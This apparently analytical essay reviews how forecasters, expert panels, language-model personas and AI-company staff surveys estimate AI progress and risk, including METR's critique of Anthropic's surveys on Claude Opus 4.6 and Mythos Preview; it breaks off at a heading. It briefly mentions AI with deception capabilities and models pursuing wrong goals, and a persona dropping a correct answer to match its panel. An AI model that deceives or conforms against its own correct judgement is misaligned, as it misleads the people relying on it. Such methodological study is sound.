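Some of the tournament's questions had early deadlines, so there is now a partial check on who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for 38 of 172 questions. Both groups expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate. The first three rows of this table concern language models' scores on standard tests.

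| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

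A year after that gold-medal result, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores on the 2026 Olympiad, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026).

The four outcomes all have much the same cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, so someone who underestimated that improvement would get all four wrong. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between two and four to one. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the ratios between the two columns.

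The experts did worse when change was slow. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

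The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. In a bell-shaped distribution, that is like moving from the middle of the field to the top sixth. This shows that combining many forecasts improves accuracy, but testing whether the mix of experts and superforecasters helped would require a comparison with equally large panels of only one group or the other. Even the pooled forecasts were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended current trends. A workshop could include the forecasts from such a rule alongside those of its participants with little effort.

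Members of the public did much worse, with typical accuracy equivalent to the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. This is a reason not to add people with no relevant knowledge or practice, though a company's support staff are not in that position.

The organisers had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. This was a weak test, because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and such questions do little to separate good forecasters from merely cautious ones. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on the participants with the best reciprocal scores, since people who were good at predicting their colleagues' forecasts tended to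 give lower estimates of risk, while people who were good at predicting events did not.

More of the tournament's questions will close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A panel that keeps answering

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute launched in June 2025, follows the same kinds of people for three years. It includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. They answer regular surveys instead of debating one another, so changes in their answers reflect the effect of events more than the effect of argument.

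In 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved in nine months. In the tournament, four months of debate had not closed the gap on AI risk, although that was a harder question, about harm rather than importance.

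Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

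The wording of the panel's questions has caused problems. One early question asked people to choose among descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s ...* objects that they could not answer "none of these", so anyone who expected a different outcome had to choose the nearest fit. The question also asked people to predict other panellists' verdicts. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" does not necessarily think rapid progress has a 25% chance, and the institute had to correct its description of the results.

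METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a smaller pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how certain hypothetical developments in AI would affect society. Everyone had to assume that the developments had occurred, which removed disagreement about whether they would happen and left only disagreement about their effects. A sample of 18 is too small to show much about how the two groups differ, but a company workshop could use the same design.

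Participants in the 2026 survey also forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened in April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

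The median expert expected AI to manage an eight-hour task in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reports that the length of task AI can manage is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that publicly available models reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks. The 27-hour figure is for 50% reliability, so it doesn't settle the panel's question. But if the task length at 80% reliability has doubled at the same rate since May, it passed eight hours in the autumn of 2026, well before all three groups' forecasts.

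By the superforecasters' own reasoning, faster progress should raise their estimates of risk. After the 2022 tournament, 78 of its superforecasters answered a follow-up survey. In the tournament, their median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 had been 0.225%. When the survey asked them to assume that AGI arrived by 2070, their median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, but they gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by then. The 2026 panel's superforecasters give AGI about a 40% chance by 2047 and 80% by 2100, so their figure for 2070 must lie in between. If the 2022 group had used that range and kept its other views, its estimate of extinction would have been roughly 0.5% to 0.8%, though this calculation mixes medians and different definitions of AGI. That is still well below 2%, the median tournament forecast of the AI experts who answered the follow-up survey, so faster progress accounts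 for only part of the disagreement. The rest is about how AGI would behave and how well people would respond. The earliest of the tournament's questions about harm from AI doesn't close until 2030.

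## Expert panels that put numbers on AI risks

The persuasion tournament defined an AI catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Newer expert panels have estimated smaller or more specific harms, such as $100 billion in losses by 2030 or a year's damage from ransomware. These studies test the estimating part of a workshop. Nearly all the panellists were specialists, and none of the studies compared them with a mixed group.

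### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. Between rounds, the 272 participants saw charts of one another's answers and read the reasons for them.

The researchers invited people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and accepted volunteers through a public form. Of the 826 people they approached directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were in Europe or North America, and only nine worked for leading AI companies. A total of 214 people finished all three rounds.

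The panel concluded that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to these risks, but its entry rules excluded most people who were only users or members of the public. The head of customer support in the invented workshop, for example, would probably not have qualified.

Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so environmental harm had 34 potential raters and lack of transparency had 163. People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. When all 272 experts could choose their three main concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, but it came 20th for severity among those who rated it.

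The study defined "catastrophic" harm, the highest of its five levels, as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. But $100 billion and a million deaths are equally bad only if a life is worth $100,000, so the financial threshold is much easier to reach. A risk that costs $20 billion a year would reach it within five years if the expert added up the losses. Readers who take "catastrophic" to mean mass death may therefore be picturing something much worse than some of the experts were.

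### What the headline figures refer to

The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for four of the risks, under business as usual and with cost-effective "pragmatic mitigations".

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
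| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, assumes business as usual. With mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%. The claim that all 24 were above 5% comes from the estimates with mitigations. The two sets of estimates are hard to compare because the researchers described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies.

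The study's catastrophic figure is an average of probabilities, so 20% doesn't mean that a fifth of the panel expected a catastrophe. MIT's *Severity & Concern*, a page of interactive charts from the study, wrongly describes the figure as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic".

Readers also cannot add up the risks, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The chance of at least one could be as low as the highest single figure, 21.5%, if all the risks described the same few disasters. The researchers warn that they did not ask about this combined probability.

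One of the study's researchers, Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, summarised the results on an online forum. In a comment there, Vasco Grilo, who was not part of the project, wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would barely change, he suggested, AI may have become associated with dangers that already existed. The study has no estimate for a world without AI, so its results don't show whether he is right. A workshop could get such an estimate by asking for the probability of the same harm with and without the company's model.

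### Agreement and accuracy

The researchers published the data but did not report in the study's main text how far the answers moved between rounds. Small changes would be hard to interpret because the survey filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, so keeping them took no effort. Even large changes towards the middle wouldn't show that the panel had become more accurate, since everyone saw the same charts, comments and AI-written summaries of the comments.

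The researchers report that experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, and they set no test for consensus on severity. For dangerous capabilities, they give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which shows how much the average might vary with another sample of similar experts. Individual answers and the true value could lie far outside that interval.

The researchers did test for consensus on how vulnerable each group was, on a scale of 1 to 5. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it. (A supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) The panel reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of 5, "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. The rule may explain part of this difference, because a median of 5 requires about half of the answers to be 5, whereas a median of 3 can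 come from a panel with few 3s.

The researchers say that their figures broadly agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since estimates of 2% and 20% would count as agreeing. They also acknowledge that they chose participants for their knowledge rather than their forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. A few questions about events in 2026 would have given readers some idea of how accurate the panel was.

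### Splitting a cyberattack into factors

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation in Paris that works on AI risk management, starts its estimates from a world without AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the expected damage in a year:

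Annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

To estimate an attack's probability of success, the researchers split it into steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each step's probability is the chance that it works if the previous step worked, so multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

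The researchers first set a baseline for each factor from past cases and security reports. Experts then estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve a certain benchmark task and all easier ones. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. When a company tests a new model, it can look up the estimates for the hardest task the model solves.

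Human experts estimated these changes for only one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They supplied the estimates using the IDEA protocol. Superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds, which is an unusual role for generalists.

Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. Each estimate was supposed to include a range, a confidence level and a written reason, and the experts went through everything twice. The process takes weeks or months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reanalysed the answers in *Scalable Delphi* and found that 13% of the spaces for reasons were blank. A company's support staff would probably leave even more of them blank.

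Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. For quantities, the spread also grew as the AI's assumed ability rose. Some of the spread came from apparent mistakes. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI made attackers less effective, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. A facilitator can check for such answers before the discussion.

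Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. They see a high correlation as a sign that an expert is taking the others' disagreement into account. But an expert who gives a narrow range far from the average may be overconfident or may know something the others don't.

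The researchers used a simulation to combine the experts' answers. A computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. At both levels of AI ability for which the researchers compared totals, the mean was higher than three quarters of the simulated results because a few very high results pulled it up.

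In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the estimated damage, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. But for eight of the nine, the estimates of AI's effect came from a language model simulating experts, and a human specialist checked them for implausible values. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

### How small disagreements multiply

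The invented figures below show what happens when two people disagree modestly about each of five factors. The second person's answer is always 1.5 times the first's.

| Factor | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 300 |
| Probability of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Probability of completing the attack from there | 20% | 30% |
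| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Expected damage each year | $40 million | $304 million |

Suppose two people each estimate a risk by multiplying five factors, and one person's estimate is 1.5 times the other's on every factor. One total will be 7.6 times the other, although the two people would probably say that they roughly agree. With ten factors, it would be 58 times the other. The gap is smaller if each person is higher on some factors and lower on others. If the direction of each disagreement were random, the gap with five factors would typically be about 2.5 times. But people who think AI is powerful will tend to give higher estimates for every factor.

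Splitting up the estimate at least gives panelists something to discuss. If two of them gave only totals of $40 million and $304 million, they wouldn't know which records to check.

Splitting an attack into more steps can make the estimate worse if people forget that the steps are related. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the same skill decides all five, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. SaferAI's experts were supposed to allow for this by estimating each step as if the previous one had worked, but someone filling in 50 boxes may forget to. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence. Checking that assumption soon becomes impractical as factors are added, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45.

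### What the 2026 workshop left open

In discussions that Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026, 22 experts did not settle who should make these estimates. People who understand both a field such as cybersecurity and the effects of AI on it give the most meaningful answers, but there are few of them. Some generalist forecasters may do as well on certain questions, but the participants doubted that this would extend to highly technical ones, such as how much a certain AI skill would help with one step of a cyberattack. The evidence on superforecasters in earlier sections can't settle this, because it comes mainly from world events that anyone could follow in the news.

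They also disagreed about how much detail a risk model needs. Many were sceptical of complicated models, because precise calculations with poor data can give a false sense of accuracy. Models that cover only a few ways for harm to happen tend to underestimate the total risk. Such an estimate can still help a company compare two safeguards, but it can't show that an AI model is safe enough to release.

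Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers rely so heavily on expert judgement partly because tests of AI models are not good enough. Experiments could replace some of the experts' guesses. For example, researchers could give novice hackers a task, let half of them use an AI model, and compare the difference in the two groups' results with what the panel expected. This would test the panel's estimate of how much the model helps novices, but it wouldn't show how often criminals will attack.

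The participants saw a trade-off in choosing who should oversee such models. Involving more people can make a process more legitimate, but it can also make agreement harder and give interested parties more opportunities to apply pressure.

The projects in this section are not fully independent of each other. Four people co-wrote both the workshop paper and the Delphi study, and one of the four led SaferAI's cyber project. Many of the Delphi study's authors also served on its panel. If the projects reach similar conclusions, that may be partly because the same people worked on them.

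### Language models as panellists

If experts are scarce and the forms are long, an organiser may want to use AI instead. Lorenz and Fritz tested this by giving a language model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona made an estimate with reasons, another instance of the model summarised the answers anonymously, and the personas then revised their estimates. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, which provided one of the human panels for comparison.

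To test the personas on questions with known answers, the researchers took AI systems' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the personas to estimate it from the others. The two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for an average of the remaining scores. The estimates became far less accurate when the researchers removed the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, so the models were using what they knew about those systems.

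Memorization doesn't seem to explain the result, because the errors were about three to four times as large when the researchers asked for Cybench scores without showing any others. But the models estimated their own uncertainty poorly, and the ranges they gave as plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Estimating a test score from similar scores is also much easier than estimating how often criminals will succeed.

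For questions without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz compared the models with human panels. In an earlier study of AI-assisted malware, two human panels had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them and Opus 4.1 within 13. Because the two panels were so far apart, agreeing with one of them is weak evidence of being right.

The models did worse on quantities. At the highest level of AI ability in the ransomware study, the human experts' median was 30 groups of attackers, up from a baseline of 10. GPT-5.1's median was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. In SaferAI's own comparison, a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave quantities up to 70% lower than the human experts did. Some models guess high and others low, so an organiser can't apply the same correction to all of them. Newer models may also behave differently.

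Revising answers after seeing the rest of the panel can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, as happened with a question about ransom payments. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The question was meant to be about the size of a payment when a victim does pay, but four of the five personas in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The one Opus persona that read the question as intended answered $575,000, then saw that the others were far lower, decided it was an outlier, and cut its answer to $275,000. The GPT persona that had read the question correctly kept its answer and pointed out that the others might be answering a different question.

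When the researchers reworded the question, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000. An organiser could use language models this way to find confusing questions before a workshop. Running all the paper's experiments cost about $530.

The personas added very little diversity. On the ransomware questions, estimates from different personas of the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points at first, and by only 0.5 points after the personas saw the summary. Estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 points afterward. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average malware estimate by only 2 or 3 points. The human experts in the ransomware study also moved closer together, but kept about three quarters of their original spread.

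A company that wants varied answers from AI would therefore do better to use several models than several personas, though the models may still share errors because they probably learned from much of the same text. A persona called "head of customer support" can produce the concerns that people in that job usually have, which may help when listing risks. But it lacks private knowledge, such as what customers complained about last week, and that knowledge is the main reason to invite the person who holds the job. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the AI panellist would be estimating the dangers of its own kind of system.

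### The case against a single probability

All the surveys and models described above use probability estimates. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single number does not distinguish randomness from ignorance. Lohn, who also co-wrote the workshop paper, works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which he calls Belief. Two sides have no star, so the probability is at most 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much you don't know.

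For an AI catastrophe, Lohn suggests dividing a total of 1 among the evidence that it will happen (C), the evidence that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). He calculates the probability as C/(C + N). Two people can then both say 25% and mean very different things:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
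| Second person | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 99.7% | 25% |

The first person thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring, so more research would be pointless for them. The second has hardly any evidence and could find more research very useful.

The approach also allows another reading of the debate between sceptics and concerned experts, whose probabilities began at 0.1% and 25%. Mathematically, both groups could see the same evidence for catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only over the evidence against it, which the sceptics would put at 0.4995 and the concerned group at 0.0015. Nobody asked the experts about this, so Lohn does not claim that they believed it. If they did, the facilitator should spend the time on reasons to expect safety rather than on more stories about disaster.

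Combining people's answers is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, and their evidence is independent, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, a common method, Dempster's rule, gives 4.2%. For the same answers, Yager's rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

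Dempster's rule has the same weakness as extremizing estimates of rare events. It treats 50% as neutral, so it counts estimates of 15% and 20% as evidence against catastrophe, even if both experts started at 1% and found reasons to go higher. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce strange and varied results, and that people may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have less practice with them. He values these measures mainly as a way to describe a risk clearly.

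Defenders of probability can reply that any decision implies a probability. Suppose delaying a release would cost a company $10 million and would certainly prevent a harm that costs $200 million. A company that wants the lowest expected cost should delay if the harm's probability is above 5%. It can't decide from a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, because 5% lies between them. But whether or not it delays, it will act as though the probability were above or below 5%.

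That is a good reason to keep asking for probabilities, and Lohn himself recommends doing so. But the company may care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about expected cost, and it usually has a third option, finding out more before deciding. It couldn't judge from the 25% alone whether an investigation was worth paying for. So Lohn suggests also asking how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

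In a mixed workshop, these questions would help identify people who write 50% because they have no idea. Someone with equally strong evidence on both sides could answer 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while someone with no evidence could answer 0, 0 and 1. Lohn's formula gives no probability for the second person because it would divide zero by zero. The organiser would have to decide, preferably in advance, whether to leave that person out of the average.

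## Staff surveys inside AI companies

AI companies already ask their employees to judge what new models can do. The best-documented surveys come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has used the answers to help decide which safety rules apply to a model. These surveys are evidence about only the staff part of a workshop, because people answered individually, without scenarios or group discussion. Most of the questions were about AI's abilities, not the probability of harm.

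### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's safety policy in February 2026 required extra precautions for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to identify the most immediate risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the company had to decide whether the model had reached that threshold.

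Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to decide whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested it. Automated tests could no longer rule this out because Opus 4.6 had passed most of them. In one test, a model had to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

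The survey asked whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools would probably turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely and three said it was likely. Two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely", because several of them had given other answers that didn't fit. Some, for example, thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five had either been judging an easier or different threshold, or lowered their estimate of the model's chances on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

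The choice of which technical staff to survey also affected the results. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, who might know less about what the model could do. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, which was lower than the heavy users' estimates.

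### METR's objections

Anthropic used the survey in a report on the risks of its models. METR, a group that tests AI models, reviewed that use in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The review's most serious objections to the survey concern the answer options and people's ability to judge how AI affects their own work.

The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% had to give the same answer, although a company would treat those risks very differently. Counting the people above 50% can even rank two panels the wrong way round:

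| Invented panel of 16 | People above 50% | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 40% | 0 | 40% |
| Fourteen say 1% and two say 90% | 2 | 12% |

METR recommends adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and its introduction said the answers would be one of the main inputs in ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. An employee could easily guess which answer would be more convenient. METR considers this a minor problem and suggests more neutral wording.

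METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only on the answers that implied a higher risk. Clarifying a question is good practice, but people can misread it in either direction. Suppose four of 16 employees believe that the model could replace a researcher, and a quarter of each group misreads the question. One of the four answers "unlikely" and three of the other 12 answer "likely", so six people answer "likely" at first. Following up with only those six lowers the count to three, while following up with all 16 corrects it to four.

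In this example, the selective follow-up still gets closer to the truth than the first count did. But it can only lower the result, and people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic could contact the five only because it knew who had given which answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

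One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no", and told METR that they had clearly been answering a different question. In its original review, METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the probability was below 50% and one had not given a direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and dropped the point from its updated review.

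The sample was also small. If 17% of technical staff believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. A larger sample would reduce that chance, but it would not correct errors that most of the staff share.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review, an arrangement METR wants to avoid in future.

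### The survey on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran a similar survey of 18 people about its next major model and reported the results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company did not talk to the respondents about their answers this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers again.

| | Opus 4.6, first answers | Opus 4.6, after follow-up | Mythos Preview |
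|---|---|---|---|
| Already a replacement for an entry-level researcher | 2 of 16 | None | 1 of 18 |
| Could become one within three months | 3 of 16 | None | 4 of 18 |

The first answers were almost the same for both models, although Mythos Preview was much more capable. The published totals alone jump from none to five, which could suggest that the staff had changed their minds about how close AI was to replacing them. The samples are too small to tell whether opinion stayed the same, and the wording differed slightly, since the four people in the last column gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance. Still, a company that wants to follow its staff's views over time should publish the first answers for every model and treat them all the same way.

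The survey also mattered less to the decision because Anthropic had changed its policy. The new threshold was whether a model could replace all of the company's researchers, or speed up AI progress enough to fit roughly two years of it into one. A survey question about entry-level researchers is weak evidence of either. Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, in deciding that Mythos Preview fell below the threshold. The officer had talked to employees and watched how they used the model. The company admitted that it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

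So one person's overall impression replaced a survey with known flaws. The officer may well have learned more from long conversations than from a form with 18 replies, and the card includes examples of the model's mistakes. But outsiders can check a survey's wording and count its answers, as METR did, which they can't do with an impression.

### What fourfold productivity means

In a separate survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI at all. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Anthropic estimated that overall progress in AI research was less than twice as fast, because research also depends on computing power, and researchers need to test promising ideas at a large scale. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

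The card does not give the formula. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles the rate of progress, then a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. If the staff were exaggerating and the real gain was only twofold, progress would be about 1.1 times as fast. Exaggeration therefore barely affects Anthropic's conclusion, which depends much more on the assumed link between productivity and progress.

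The two surveys probably err in opposite directions. The framing of the replacement survey encouraged staff to understate what the model could do, while people who enjoy using a tool may overstate how much it helps them. A company cannot assume that its employees are generally alarmist or complacent about AI, because the same people may be either, depending on the question.

Anthropic also checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but it was smaller than it had first seemed or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that checking only the positive claims introduces some bias. METR found the same weakness in the follow-up on Opus 4.6.

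Anthropic has kept using staff reports in its later system cards. METR suspects that the productivity figures in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were also too high. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's position in October of that year as questioning the method of Anthropic's risk report while affirming that the risk is low.

### Checking self-reports against measurement

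The clearest evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on real tasks from projects they knew well, and AI use was randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They took about 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

AI models have improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence of how useful they are now. METR repeated it in late 2025, when the results pointed towards a speed-up, but some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the second trial may have understated the benefit. The first trial is still relevant because skilled people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped or slowed them down. Their errors were mostly in the same direction, so asking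 more people would not have averaged them out.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but across three questions about the value of their work, the median response was that it was only 1.4 to 2 times as high with AI.

Staff can honestly report that AI greatly speeds up their work but adds much less to its value. For example, a researcher might use AI for a month to complete two important analyses and build ten dashboards that nobody really needs. Without AI, each analysis would have taken half a month and each dashboard 0.3 months, or four months in total, so she reports that AI makes her four times as fast. But without AI she would have skipped the dashboards and still finished both analyses that month. If each analysis is worth 10 points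 and each dashboard half a point, AI has raised the value of her month's work from 20 points to 25, or by a quarter.

METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking of speed in this way. It recommends asking about value instead, although people find value harder to judge. Two of METR's own questions about value produced different answers when the answers should have been nearly the same.

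The survey shows other signs of exaggeration. METR examined seven people who had said on at least two questions that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both were overstating the gain. It was suspicious of two others. A fifth probably did have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. It couldn't judge the remaining two.

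METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group surveyed. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their answers, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI. To test whether knowing about the trial makes estimates more accurate or leads to overcorrection, a company could tell a random half of its staff about it before asking for their estimates, then compare both halves' estimates with measured output.

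The survey has its own weaknesses. METR recruited many participants through its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

For companies, METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, in the hope that their answers will be less biased. Their answers may be less biased about the value of finished output, but a manager who has paid for the tools may want them to succeed, and may not see the hours staff spend correcting the AI's mistakes. A mixed group could ask both managers and staff, and discuss any large difference between their answers.

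Measurements inside Anthropic suggest that at least part of the productivity gain is real. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Individual employees also produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring more productive people doesn't fully explain the increase. However, more output doesn't necessarily mean more value. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced, and some of the unread work, such as dashboards, may be unnecessary.

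### Staff compared with the public

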